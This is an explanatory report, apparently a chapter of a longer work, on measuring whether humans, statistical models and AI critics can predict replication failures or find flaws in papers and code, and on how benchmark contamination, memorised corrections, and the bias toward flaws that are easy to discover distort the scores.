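| SCORE (2026) | 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, 2009–2018 |

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) was a programme of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, to find cheap ways of judging whether published claims are credible. Its organisers therefore collected forecasts from people and machines as well as replications. Of the 164 papers, 49.3% replicated by the usual rule, after weighting for papers with several claims. For another 9.7%, the replication found a significant result that contradicted the original pattern. Tyner and colleagues note that in earlier projects, too, about half of well-powered replications succeeded.

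A success rate near one half is convenient for testing, because a critic can't score well by giving every paper the same verdict. But the replicated papers aren't a random sample of the literature. The SCORE teams started replications of 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, and feasibility largely determined which ones. An expensive study that follows people for years is much harder to repeat than a short online experiment.

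### Scoring a forecast

A critic that gives a probability should lose more for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

**Brier score** = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the study replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two critics forecast whether the same four studies will replicate.

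| | Cautious critic | Penalty | Confident critic | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (replicated) | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Study 2 (replicated) | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Study 3 (failed) | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Study 4 (failed) | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | | 0.145 | | 0.2275 |

Both critics are on the right side of 0.5 for three of the four studies, but the confident critic has a much worse score because of one bad miss. Its score is barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 every time.

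The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* explains the three components of the Brier score. *Calibration* is how well the stated probabilities match actual rates, so that about 20% of the studies given a forecast of 0.2 replicate. *Resolution* is how far the forecasts separate studies that replicate from those that don't. *Uncertainty* depends only on the test set and equals the replication rate times the failure rate. If half the studies replicate, uncertainty is 0.25. If 20% do, it is 0.16, and a forecaster can get that score by saying 0.2 every time. A Brier score of 0.18 would be good in the first case but worse than that constant forecast in the second.

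### Markets and early statistical models

People were the first to forecast which studies would replicate. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the organisers read the final price as a probability. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) summarises a paper by Michael Gordon and colleagues that pooled four such projects. On 103 replications, the markets were right 73% of the time, and surveys of researchers did slightly worse.

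In SCORE, some forecasters traded in markets and others discussed papers in structured groups. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both methods against 37 replications. Each had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the probability that a study that replicated received a higher forecast than one that failed, so guessing gives 0.5.

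Prediction markets have performed less well on some sets of studies. The blog post *Prediction Markets of Replicability* reanalyses the markets for the 2015 psychology project and finds that they did not do significantly better than betting that every replication would fail. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. They conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

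Simple statistical models were about as accurate as people at predicting which studies would replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd et al., 2019) trained a model on basic features of the original studies. In a preregistered test, the model predicted 71% of outcomes correctly, with an AUC of 0.73. Useful features included the sample size, the effect size, and whether the claim was about one variable or an interaction between two. Later models also used the wording of papers, and researchers applied one to more than 14,000 psychology articles.

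Vu and Faridani forecast replication using only the strength of the original statistical evidence and the distribution of such evidence in the field. On 70 studies, their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for prediction markets. The difference is too small to matter, and the markets did better in social science (0.190 against 0.217). But the traders could read the papers, knew the fields, and may have known the authors' reputations, and on average they still had no visible advantage over a formula.

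*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three automated forecasting systems in SCORE, which used methods such as simulated markets and graphs of related knowledge. None could separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Few replication outcomes were available, so the systems had learned mainly to predict the judgments of human experts.

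In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) describe a market of software agents trained on 402 replications, with 41 features extracted from each paper. In 2023 they ran it on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were not yet public. Despite this training, its final prices all lay between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that every claim would replicate, but only 17 did. When researchers traded alongside the agents, the average error fell in four of the six fields, but the combined market predicted only 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly.

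### Forecasts in the age of language models

The main public test of newer methods is the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. It was open to language models, agents built on them and older machine-learning methods. Teams received past outcomes for training and then had to estimate the probability that each new claim would replicate.

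| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, least trusted fifth | Replication rate, most trusted fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | about 50% | 4 points higher |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 29% | 61% |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which covers the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The second-round forecasts were clearly better than chance. The human forecasts in SCORE were more accurate, though they covered a different set of claims.

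Part of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the programme. Claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and teams in the second round could train on outcomes from the first. The third round, which opened in April 2026, used studies of health behaviour from another project, and nearly half the teams scored worse than the know-nothing forecast. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* attributes much of the decline to calibration. Teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55%, but the rate in the third round was 46%. That round had only 41 claims, so a few unexpected outcomes could also have changed whether a team beat the know-nothing forecast.

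The scores somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy, because the organisers compared each team's best-performing model, which they could identify only after the outcomes were known. The round summaries also don't separate language models from other methods, so readers can't tell from them how well a current model forecasts after reading a whole paper. In April, Brian Nosek, who heads the Center, told The New York Times (2026) that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but was not accurate enough to use alone. The Center's target is a Brier score consistently below 0.20.

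### Simulated participants

A language model can also take the place of the participants. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 text-only experiments from Many Labs 2. Nine had replicated with people and five hadn't. In one of the 14, people are more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a $30 item than on a $250 item.

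The team asked each of four models to answer the questions 1,000 times and ran the original statistical test on the answers. If the simulated participants showed the effect, the team counted that as a forecast that the study would replicate. The main result was an F1 of 77% for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model.

The F1 score of 77% is weaker than it looks. The model produced usable answers for only 11 of the 14 studies. Its precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.71 imply that it got eight of those 11 right, correctly predicting five of the seven successes and three of the four failures. Predicting success for all 11 would have given an F1 of 78%. The 77% was also among the highest scores from 15 combinations of model and randomness setting. Mistral's scores at other settings ranged from 36% to 80%, and the highest was based on five studies.

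The simulated answers were often unrealistically uniform, which inflated the effects. One simulated effect reached 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.0. These models are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. They may also have memorized the results of famous experiments, which would make their forecasts look better than they are.

### Models that redo the work

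Agents can also carry out a replication themselves. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 SCORE studies, of which 20 had replicated. For the analysis, the agents received the new data that human replicators had used and, in the main test, the code as well. They had to plan the analysis, run it and decide whether the claim held. GPT-5 agreed with the human team in 77% of cases, o3 in 67% and GPT-5-mini in 49%.

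The agents had the data, so these figures measure data analysis rather than foresight. Many errors arose when an agent changed the calculation while translating the code into Python. Finding suitable data was harder. Among 19 studies whose replication data were online, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 63% and every required source for only 16%.

Reproduction can cover far more papers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 analysed 180 published studies five times each. For each study, it received the claim, the paper and the data, but not the original code. Some studies' original data were unavailable, so the team supplied data from a replication instead.

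Opus 4.7 produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. It reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of them, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 had similar results. On 82 studies that human analysts had also examined, Opus 4.7 agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the human analysts in 83%.

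The 95% is not evidence that the model was more accurate than the human analysts. The humans could choose any defensible analysis, while the model was told to test the specific claim and may have stayed closer to the paper. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with those of the human analysts (0.11). Agreement with the paper is also the wrong target for a critic when the paper is wrong, since an analyst that always sided with the paper would score 100% on this measure without ever finding a flaw.

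A reanalysis can disagree with a paper that contains no error. In SCORE's study, independent analysts reanalyzed 100 papers, and 74% of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion. Many of the rest may have differed because of reasonable choices about which variables to include. A critic could treat a disagreement as a reason to look more closely, but someone would still have to find out which choice caused it.

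### Did the critic find a flaw or learn the odds?

A model can forecast replication well without being able to critique the studies. Suppose a test set has 50 surprising claims from small samples, of which 15 replicated, and 50 unsurprising claims from large samples, of which 35 replicated. A model that has learned only this pattern, and evaluates none of the experiments, would assign a 0.3 probability of replication to each surprising claim and 0.7 to each of the others. It would get 70 of the 100 right and have a Brier score of 0.21, close to the results of the markets and the early statistical models.

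Such a forecast can still be useful to an editor, because a small sample and a p-value just under 0.05 are real weaknesses. Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 in experimental economics, psychology or social science has a 10% to 25% chance of replicating at the original sample size. For economics research that uses larger samples, they estimate 34% to 50%. But a warning based on these weaknesses applies equally to the sound and unsound studies that share them, so it doesn't show that the critic can find what is wrong with a particular study.

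A tester can separate the two abilities by pairing each failed study with one that replicated, from the same field and with a similar sample size, p-value and type of claim. The critic then has to pick the one that failed. A critic that relies only on these features will be right about half the time, so a score well above that must come from something else in the papers or from memory of the outcomes.

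An easier check is to run the critic twice, once with the whole paper and once with only the claim and its statistics. If the scores are equal, the rest of the paper didn't help the critic. In a similar comparison for their reanalyses, Holtdirk and colleagues found that the model recovered 24% of effect sizes with the full paper and 22% with only the abstract. The model had the data both times, but the method would work for forecasts too.

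The tester can also edit the paper to check the critic's reason. Suppose the critic gives the music experiment a 20% chance of replicating and says this is because the music group took its test in the morning and the other group in the evening. The tester changes the paper so that both groups take the test in the morning and leaves everything else the same. If the forecast stays at 20%, the time of day was not the reason for it. If the forecast changes only when the tester raises the sample size from 80 to 800, the critic was probably relying on how often small studies replicate.

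None of these checks can reveal a flaw that isn't in the paper. If chance produced the original result, weak evidence may be the only problem the critic can find. Vu and Faridani's model predicts outcomes well without assuming any misconduct or faulty measurement, which suggests that many failures came from chance. A critic that reports no specific flaw in such a paper may be right, even though the study later fails to replicate.

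A successful replication can be just as misleading about the critic. If the replicators copy the schedule of the music experiment, the new morning group may also outperform the new evening group, and the study will replicate. That result would count against the critic's forecast even though its objection was correct. To confirm the objection, someone would have to change the schedule and see whether the effect disappears. Most replication projects don't make such changes because they aim to stay close to the original design.

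## When the model already knows the answer

A test on past flaws relies on published answers, so the critic may already have had access to them through training or search. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated critic can describe a flaw perfectly and still be unable to find a similar one in a new paper.

### Five ways an answer can leak

For the invented preprint about networks, the answer is that Lemma 4 holds only if every node has at most three links. A critic could learn this, or get a strong hint of it, in five ways.

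| Leak | In the example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The correction | The training data include the PubPeer comment | Use flaws disclosed after the training cutoff |
| Later work that avoids the error | The training data include papers that state the lemma with the extra condition and never mention the preprint | None that is reliable |
| The repaired version | The training data include the authors' second version | Use works repaired after the training cutoff |
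| Web search | The critic looks up the title and finds the withdrawal notice | Turn search off or block the notice |
| History and metadata | A file name or version label reveals the withdrawal; in software, the repository contains the later fix | Clean the files and delete later changes |

Later work that avoids the error is the hardest leak to deal with, because nothing in it refers to the preprint. If five papers from 2024 state the lemma with the extra condition, a model trained on them may flag the preprint's version even if nothing in its training data says that version is wrong. The flag is still good evidence that the critic is useful now, since a referee in 2026 could have read the same papers, but it is weak evidence that the critic would have caught the error in 2023, before those papers existed.

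### Why the disclosure date matters more than the work's age

The OpenBSD flaw from 1998 would be a safe test item for a model whose training data end in December 2025, because nobody described it publicly until 2026. A much newer paper, posted in January 2025 and withdrawn that March, would be unsafe for the same model because the training data could include the withdrawal. Training on an old work without its correction may even make the test harder, since a model trained on a paper with a false lemma and ten papers that cite it may be more likely to treat the lemma as true.

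The relevant date is when the flaw first left a public trace. In software this can be earlier than the CVE entry, because developers may publish the fix first. A tester who sorts vulnerabilities by CVE date can therefore count one as unseen even though the fix was in the model's training data. *SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier date. It tests AI systems on repairing 161 defects that exposed passwords, private records or other sensitive information, and sorts the defects by the day someone opened the public report.

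The training cutoff can be uncertain too, since some developers don't publish it. For two of their models, Zhang and colleagues used the release date instead, because a model can't have read anything written after its release. This works only if the tester knows exactly which version ran, as companies can update a model without changing its name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 53 did not identify the model precisely. Contamination affected or probably affected 47 of them, and only ten of those 47 discussed it.

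### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Date-split scoring tests for contamination by scoring a critic separately on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. Suppose a critic finds 60% of the earlier flaws and 45% of the later ones. Memory could explain the 15-percentage-point gap, but the later flaws may also be harder to find.

An older model, whose training ended before anyone disclosed either group, can help to separate the two explanations. If it finds 40% of the earlier flaws and 30% of the later ones, the earlier flaws are probably easier by about 10 points:

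**estimated effect of memory** = (60 − 45) − (40 − 30) = 5 percentage points

This assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for both models.

In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) split scores by date for vulnerabilities in Java code, but without such a comparison model. They ran each model on a sample of 200 methods (Java's name for functions) and sorted the methods by the publication date of their CVE entries. The third column of the table describes the full test set from which they drew the sample.

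| Model | Training cutoff | Test methods from before the cutoff | F1, all methods | F1, after the cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

If memory had helped, the scores should have fallen once the earlier methods were removed, but they rose for three of the four models. Szolnoki and Antal suspect that the earlier vulnerabilities are harder, which could hide an effect of memory. The rise could also be due to chance, because the sample is small. For GPT-4o, removing the earlier methods would take out only about 25 of the 200.

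Newer models show no advantage on older items either. Zhang and colleagues combined three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with six repair systems. On average, the 18 combinations solved 29.5% of the 105 defects reported by 16 February 2026, the latest of the models' cutoffs, and 31.6% of the 56 reported afterwards. With so few later defects, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of several points.

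Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, also found no measurable advantage on older samples. Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains the vulnerable and patched versions of code affected by 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Of the 834 samples, 628 come from CVEs dated 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025 CVEs. Eight models averaged 44.3% accuracy on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones. The averages are below 50% because refusals counted as errors.

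The best of the eight scored 52.1%, barely better than guessing. On both old and new samples, DeepSeek-R1 called nearly everything vulnerable, while GPT-4.1-mini called nearly everything safe. These models evidently weren't using memory of the older vulnerabilities. The result doesn't carry over to a critic that can do the task, because such a critic might also be better at using what it remembers.

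Zibaeirad and Vieira then fine-tuned (further trained) three models on five public collections of vulnerabilities. They compared results on the kernel samples whose CVE numbers appeared in a collection with results on the rest. One version of the small model Qwen3-4B improved by 33.2 points on the CVEs it had seen and by 36.0 points on the others, mainly because it stopped refusing to answer. No family of models benefited consistently from having seen a CVE.

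But a shared CVE number often didn't mean shared code. In one collection, LineVul, the researchers checked eight overlapping CVEs and found that all eight vulnerable functions were in the part held back from training. For these CVEs, the training data contained only harmless functions from the same fixes. A CVE number in the training data is therefore a poor sign of contamination, and we can learn little from the comparison about a model that was trained on the actual answer.

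### Leaks that raise the score

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leaking test functions together with their labels. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three collections of vulnerable and safe functions, then repeated this with part of the test set added to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test functions raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. Larger leaks raised F1 almost in proportion, as one would expect if the model memorised the leaked functions and did no better on the others.

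This is an extreme case, because the model was trained on the labelled answers ten times. A commercial model's training data may include a correction only once in an enormous body of text. To test for such exposure, Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the project name, the commit's identifier and the first half of its message for 100 commits from PrimeVul. No model completed any of the messages, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. The models also failed to complete any of 100 functions. GPT-3.5 Turbo still failed after fine-tuning on 1,000 complete commit messages, which was meant to overcome any earlier training against reciting text.

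Evertz and colleagues conclude that the models probably hadn't trained on this material. That conclusion is too strong, because models often can't reproduce code they were certainly trained on. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tested this with StarCoder, whose training data are public. They gave it the beginning of a piece of code and checked whether it could produce a rare word that followed. Using passages that recur within a project, this method recognised every project in the training data. Without the requirement that passages recur, it recognised only 43%.

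BenchChecker is mainly meant to detect when a model has seen the repaired version. Developers of code models usually collect recent copies of projects, which already contain the fixes for old bugs. Wu and colleagues looked for the fixes from six bug-repair benchmarks in The Stack v2, a large public training set of code, and found between 62% and 79% of them.

BenchChecker first uses rare words to test whether the model has trained on a project. It then checks whether the fix was in the project's code at the training cutoff. In the study of commercial models, the first step indicated that every model had trained on every project, so the outcome depended on the second step. That step resembles date-split scoring but uses the date of the fix instead of the date of disclosure.

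The researchers applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs that models have to repair. When they excluded the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen, the best result for GPT-4, a 2023 model, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%. The best result for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, from 2025, fell only from 78.8% to 74.7%.

Part of the drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder. Tasks that would take an engineer over an hour make up 9% of the full set and 14% to 15% of the filtered sets for these two models. If each model had kept its original success rate at every level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered GPT-4's score to 19.9% and Doubao-Seed's to 76.3%. That accounts for about a quarter of GPT-4's drop and more than half of Doubao-Seed's. Memory is the obvious explanation for much of the rest of GPT-4's drop, though the filtered tasks may differ in other ways.

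Remembering a fix helps a model more in repair than in criticism, because a repair task starts with a report that describes the bug, while a critic has to notice the flaw first. In a pairwise test, however, even a vague memory of the repaired version could help. The critic might pass that version and flag the other only because the repaired one looks familiar, without understanding either.

### Search and repository history

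An agent working on software usually receives a copy of the project's repository, which can include changes made after the flaw was fixed. Zhang and colleagues deleted every change later than the flawed version and cut the agents off from the internet, except for the connection to the language model.

One combination, OpenAI's Codex agent running on the model Qwen3.5-Plus, could still search the web because the model's provider offered search on its own servers, beyond the researchers' barrier. It solved 64 of the 161 defects with search and 58 after the researchers turned search off. Some of the difference may be chance, since agents don't solve exactly the same tasks on every run. But 64 would have been the best score of all 18 combinations, while 58 tied for third. The researchers then read the logs of all the runs and found no other case of web search.

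### Models that deny knowing about a retraction

A tester might ask the model whether it knows about the correction. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* reports trying this with three open-weight models and 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention online. The journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Given each article's title and abstract, GPT-OSS 120B failed to report the retraction in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%.

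However, the models had learned about some of the retractions. They recognised 12% to 18% of them, and when they gave a clear answer about sound articles, they wrongly claimed a retraction less than once in 1,000 cases. All three recognised the same 14 retracted articles, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one shared article. In many denials, the models wrote only that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, so they may have examined the text without drawing on what they had learned.

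A model can correctly answer that it knows of no retraction and still flag a flaw because of its training data. It only has to find one step suspicious to criticise the article, and it can do that without connecting the article's title with a retraction notice. For example, it could have learned to suspect that step from a blog post that explained the mistake without naming the article.

A model can also recall that a paper was retracted but not why. Gemma 3 correctly reported that a journal had retracted a paper on superconductivity, but attributed the retraction to fabricated data and results that others couldn't reproduce. According to the official notice, the reason was inaccurate descriptions of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. A critic with this kind of partial recall could correctly reject a paper and still miss its recorded flaw.

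A better check is to ask for the answer while withholding the evidence. Suppose a critic receives only the title and abstract of the network preprint and has to say which lemma fails and why. If it answers "Lemma 4" and describes the two triangles, it is almost certainly remembering. Wu and colleagues cite a similar test in which several leading models often identified the right file in SWE-bench Verified without information about how the project was organised. A wrong answer is inconclusive, because the critic may still remember the flaw when it sees the full text.

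### SPOT and the Paper Assistant Tool

SPOT's date filter works for GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, but it is less effective for newer models. GPT-4.1-mini's cutoff is June 2024. If the larger GPT-4.1, which was in the first SPOT test, has the same cutoff, its training data could have included some of the papers and perhaps a few early notices. Training data from late 2025 could include most of the notices and the SPOT paper itself, which describes several of the errors in detail.

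To find out whether memory could have helped in Google's later test of its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), a tester would have to check which of the 29 errors were disclosed before Gemini 3.1 Pro's training cutoff. Memory could have raised the scores of both PAT and the single model call, so it is a less obvious explanation for the 34-point gap between them.

PAT may also have looked up some of the errors it is credited with finding, unless Google blocked access to the withdrawal notices. But it uses Google Search only in its last stage, which works on flags raised by earlier stages, so a notice would more likely have confirmed a flag than supplied a new one. Anyone with the search logs could check whether PAT retrieved any notices.

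WithdrarXiv-Check is more likely than SPOT to have leaked into training data. Authors had withdrawn all of its papers by September 2024, so most of the notices were probably public before the training cutoffs of the models that Zhang and Abernethy tested in 2025. If open models fail to recall most famous retractions, they are even less likely to recall a one-sentence comment on an obscure preprint, though larger models may remember more. An easy way to check whether leaks affected the existing scores would be to split them by withdrawal date.

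### What the remedies cost

The safest way to prevent leaks through training is to use only flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, but this leaves few items. The 1,225 usable papers in WithdrarXiv-Check accumulated over roughly 17 years, or about 70 a year. At that rate, a model whose training ended six months ago would have about 35 safe items. If it found half of the flaws, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. The current rate is probably higher because arXiv has grown, but every new model makes part of the collection unsafe. In JavaVulBench, for example, 10,623 of the 12,139 test methods are safe for GPT-4o, but only 4,945 are safe for Claude Sonnet 4.

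Newly disclosed flaws in recent work are also mostly ones that people found quickly, as with SPOT's date filter. Newly disclosed flaws in old work avoid this problem, but they are only part of an already small set.

Turning off search makes the test less realistic, since a critic in actual use could check whether a cited theorem exists. Blocking only the notices lets the critic keep checking, but the tester has to find every page that repeats their content, including copies and forum threads, and then read the logs for anything the blocks missed. Deleting later changes from a repository is easier, and it removes nothing that a critic could have used when the code was new.

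Filtering out only the items that the model has probably seen allows some older ones to be used. But for the models that Wu and colleagues compared, this left only 128 to 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. BenchChecker searches only for code, so it can't detect a bug report or a discussion that explains the flaw.

Another option is to disguise the work. A tester could rewrite the network preprint so that nodes become stations, links become tracks, and Lemma 4 becomes Lemma 7. If the critic finds the flaw in the original but not in the disguised version, it was probably relying on memory. But rewriting can introduce a new error or repair the old one, so someone who understands the argument has to check every rewrite. The critic may also recognise the argument despite the new names.

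A tester can avoid leaks altogether by running a critic on new papers, storing its flags, and scoring them as corrections appear. But if a flaw takes ten years to discover, the tester will get the result long after people have stopped using that critic.

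## Which flaws are ever found, and what that hides

Even a test set without leaks contains only flaws that people found. A flaw gets into the set only if someone looks closely at the work, notices the flaw and reports it, the authors or a journal accept the report, and someone describes the flaw precisely enough for a grader to use. A flaw with a 50% chance of passing each of these five steps has about a 3% chance of being included. Random losses would only make the test set smaller, but flaws that are hard to notice or explain drop out more often, so a critic's score on the remaining flaws can be too high.

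### Five steps from flaw to test item

Few papers get a close look after publication. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) took such a look at one small field, animal experiments on treating brain injury after a type of stroke. They had set out to review the experiments, but grew suspicious because hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals while no treatment worked in patients. They checked the papers' images instead, partly by eye and partly with software that searches for duplicates.

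Of the 608 papers, 243 had problems, and in nearly all of these the authors had reused images, often to represent different experiments. Other PubPeer users had identified only five of the 243. By July 2025, journals had corrected nine of the papers and retracted three for reasons unrelated to the team's reports. Without this search, a tester relying on official notices would have learned of only those 12 papers, or 5% of the 243. The field looked suspicious from the start, so the 40% rate of problems may not be typical of other fields.

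People also tend to find the kind of flaw they are looking for. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* lists 91 papers in the journal *Molecular Cancer* that misidentify a piece of DNA or RNA used in the experiments. Other publications had cited these papers 7,932 times. Ten of the 91 have a published correction, but most such corrections responded to concerns about images.

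Many readers who notice an error don't report it. *Keep calm and carry on* cites a survey in which 59% of oncologists had noticed errors in cancer papers, but only 13% had reported one. Other readers don't read closely enough to notice errors, and 45% of the oncologists had cited a paper after reading only its abstract.

Someone with authority then has to accept the report. Shivantha, Au and colleagues reported 891 suspicious papers to 206 journals between 2017 and 2024 (*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, 2025). By April 2024 the journals had decided on only 263 of them, and the median time to a decision was 38 months. They retracted 152 papers, attached a formal warning to 75, corrected six and took no action on 30. Because journals usually agreed that something was wrong when they reached a decision, many of the 628 undecided papers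 are probably flawed too. Whether a flaw is confirmed also depends partly on who published the paper. One journal decided on 19 of 24 reports, while the publisher Termedia decided on none of 11.

Some journals won't publish complaints about flawed papers. The *COMPare* project wrote to leading medical journals about clinical trials that had not properly reported their planned outcomes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of its initial letters. Researchers who replied in other journals often made inaccurate statements, and some resorted to denial or personal attacks. Even authors who try to correct or retract their own papers have met delays and reluctance, according to *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*.

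Public discussion of a paper's problems may make a journal more likely to correct or retract it. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* compares papers whose problems people discussed online with papers whose problems stayed private. Journals corrected or retracted the first group about seven times as often. Publicity may not be the only cause, because the clearest problems may also attract the most discussion.

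Published corrections are often trivial. Among 19 errata to studies of COVID-19 treatments, *Does haste make waste?* classifies only one error as serious, a typographical mistake in an abstract. Undeclared conflicts of interest and wrongly credited authors were more common. *Correction notices in psychology* suggests errors that would change a paper's conclusions may never lead to a notice, because authors fear the stigma or journals discourage such corrections.

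### How 27,233 reports became 83 papers

The last step, requiring a precise description, removes many of the flaws that survived the first four. The table shows how many candidates were left at each stage for two datasets of flawed papers.

| Dataset | Candidates | After automated filters | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WithdrarXiv-Check | 6,018 | 2,190 | 1,225 (20%) |
| SPOT | 27,233 (1,855 withdrawn papers, 25,378 PubPeer cases) | 273 (58 and 215) | 83 (0.3%) |

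WithdrarXiv-Check dropped 64% of its candidate papers because their withdrawal comments were vague. Zhang and Abernethy then removed another 965 by hand. Some were duplicates or not in English. Others had the same withdrawal comment, citing "a crucial sign error in equation 1", apparently because arXiv had once offered authors that wording as a template.

Excluding flaws that aren't visible in the paper, such as bugs in code and bad raw data, is fair to a critic that receives only the paper. But a critic can then get a perfect score without being able to find bugs in research code, and an editor who sees only the score may not realise this.

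SPOT's candidates were already limited to reports that named a particular section, figure, equation or table. Son and colleagues then excluded papers from before 2024 and reports that required outside material, such as those about images duplicated across papers. In the field that Aquarius and colleagues studied, such duplication was the most common problem, affecting 133 of the 239 papers with image problems.

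Requiring authors to admit a flaw keeps wrong accusations out of SPOT's answer key, but it also excludes real flaws that authors deny or never respond to. The misreported trials in COMPare would often have failed this requirement. SPOT's final mix of errors therefore depends on what authors will admit, as well as on how often researchers make each kind of error.

### Retractions with no error to find

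Many journal retractions don't record an error that a critic could find, so they supply fewer test items than their number suggests. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) covers 43,261 retracted papers, most of them biomedical, but only 16,663 had a retraction notice that could be coded. Two language models sorted these notices into fraud, not fraud and unclear, and a third model settled the 297 disagreements. The models classified 1,540 of the notices, or 9%, as fraud.

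The other 91%, classed as "not fraud", combine honest errors with plagiarism, authorship disputes, ethical violations and publishers' own mistakes, which Markowitz doesn't count separately. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* has a more informative count for this purpose, in which 27% of notices cited errors or unreliable results.

Even a retraction notice that cites unreliable results may not identify an error. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* reports that 92% of retractions by the publisher Hindawi cite concerns about results or conclusions, but 77% also cite concerns about peer review. Many of these were mass retractions of papers that probably came from paper mills. The engineering society IEEE has retracted 10,094 papers, and the database tags 9,526 retractions as giving little or no information in their notices.

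A critic might also predict retractions without finding anything wrong with the research. Markowitz paired 800 fraudulent papers with 800 others from the same journals and years, then trained simple statistical models on the wording. The best one classified 76% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, for instance, perhaps because their authors had fewer real details to describe. A tester who asks a critic only whether a paper deserves retraction could mistake sensitivity to such patterns for skill at finding flaws.

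### Why easy flaws dominate the score

Suppose that a collection of papers contains 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones. People find each easy flaw at a rate of 0.5 per year and each hard one at a rate of 0.02. If these rates stay constant, the chance that someone has found a given flaw after *t* years is

**chance of discovery** = 1 − e^(−rate × *t*)

After five years, this chance is 1 − e^(−2.5), or 91.8%, for an easy flaw and 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, for a hard one. The record then contains about 92 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. Suppose a critic catches 90% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones.

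| | Easy | Hard | Total | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| The critic catches | 90 | 20 | 110 | 55% |
| Flaws on record after five years | 91.8 | 9.5 | 101.3 | |
| The critic catches | 82.6 | 1.9 | 84.5 | 83% |

The test gives the critic a recall of 83%, although the critic would catch only 55% of all the flaws. Every flaw in the answer key is real, but the score is too high because the key includes most of the easy flaws and few of the hard ones.

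The same bias can reverse the ranking of two critics. A second critic that catches 80% of easy flaws and 60% of hard ones scores 78% on this record, five points below the first critic. Its true recall is 70%, which is 15 points above the first critic's.

Waiting longer reduces the error only slowly. After 20 years, people have found nearly all the easy flaws and a third of the hard ones, and the first critic still scores 73%.

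### Weighting flaws by their chance of discovery

A tester who knows how likely people were to find each flaw can correct the score. Each recorded flaw gets a weight of one divided by its chance of discovery, so that it also stands for similar flaws that nobody found:

**weighted recall** = (total weight of the recorded flaws that the critic catches) ÷ (total weight of all recorded flaws)

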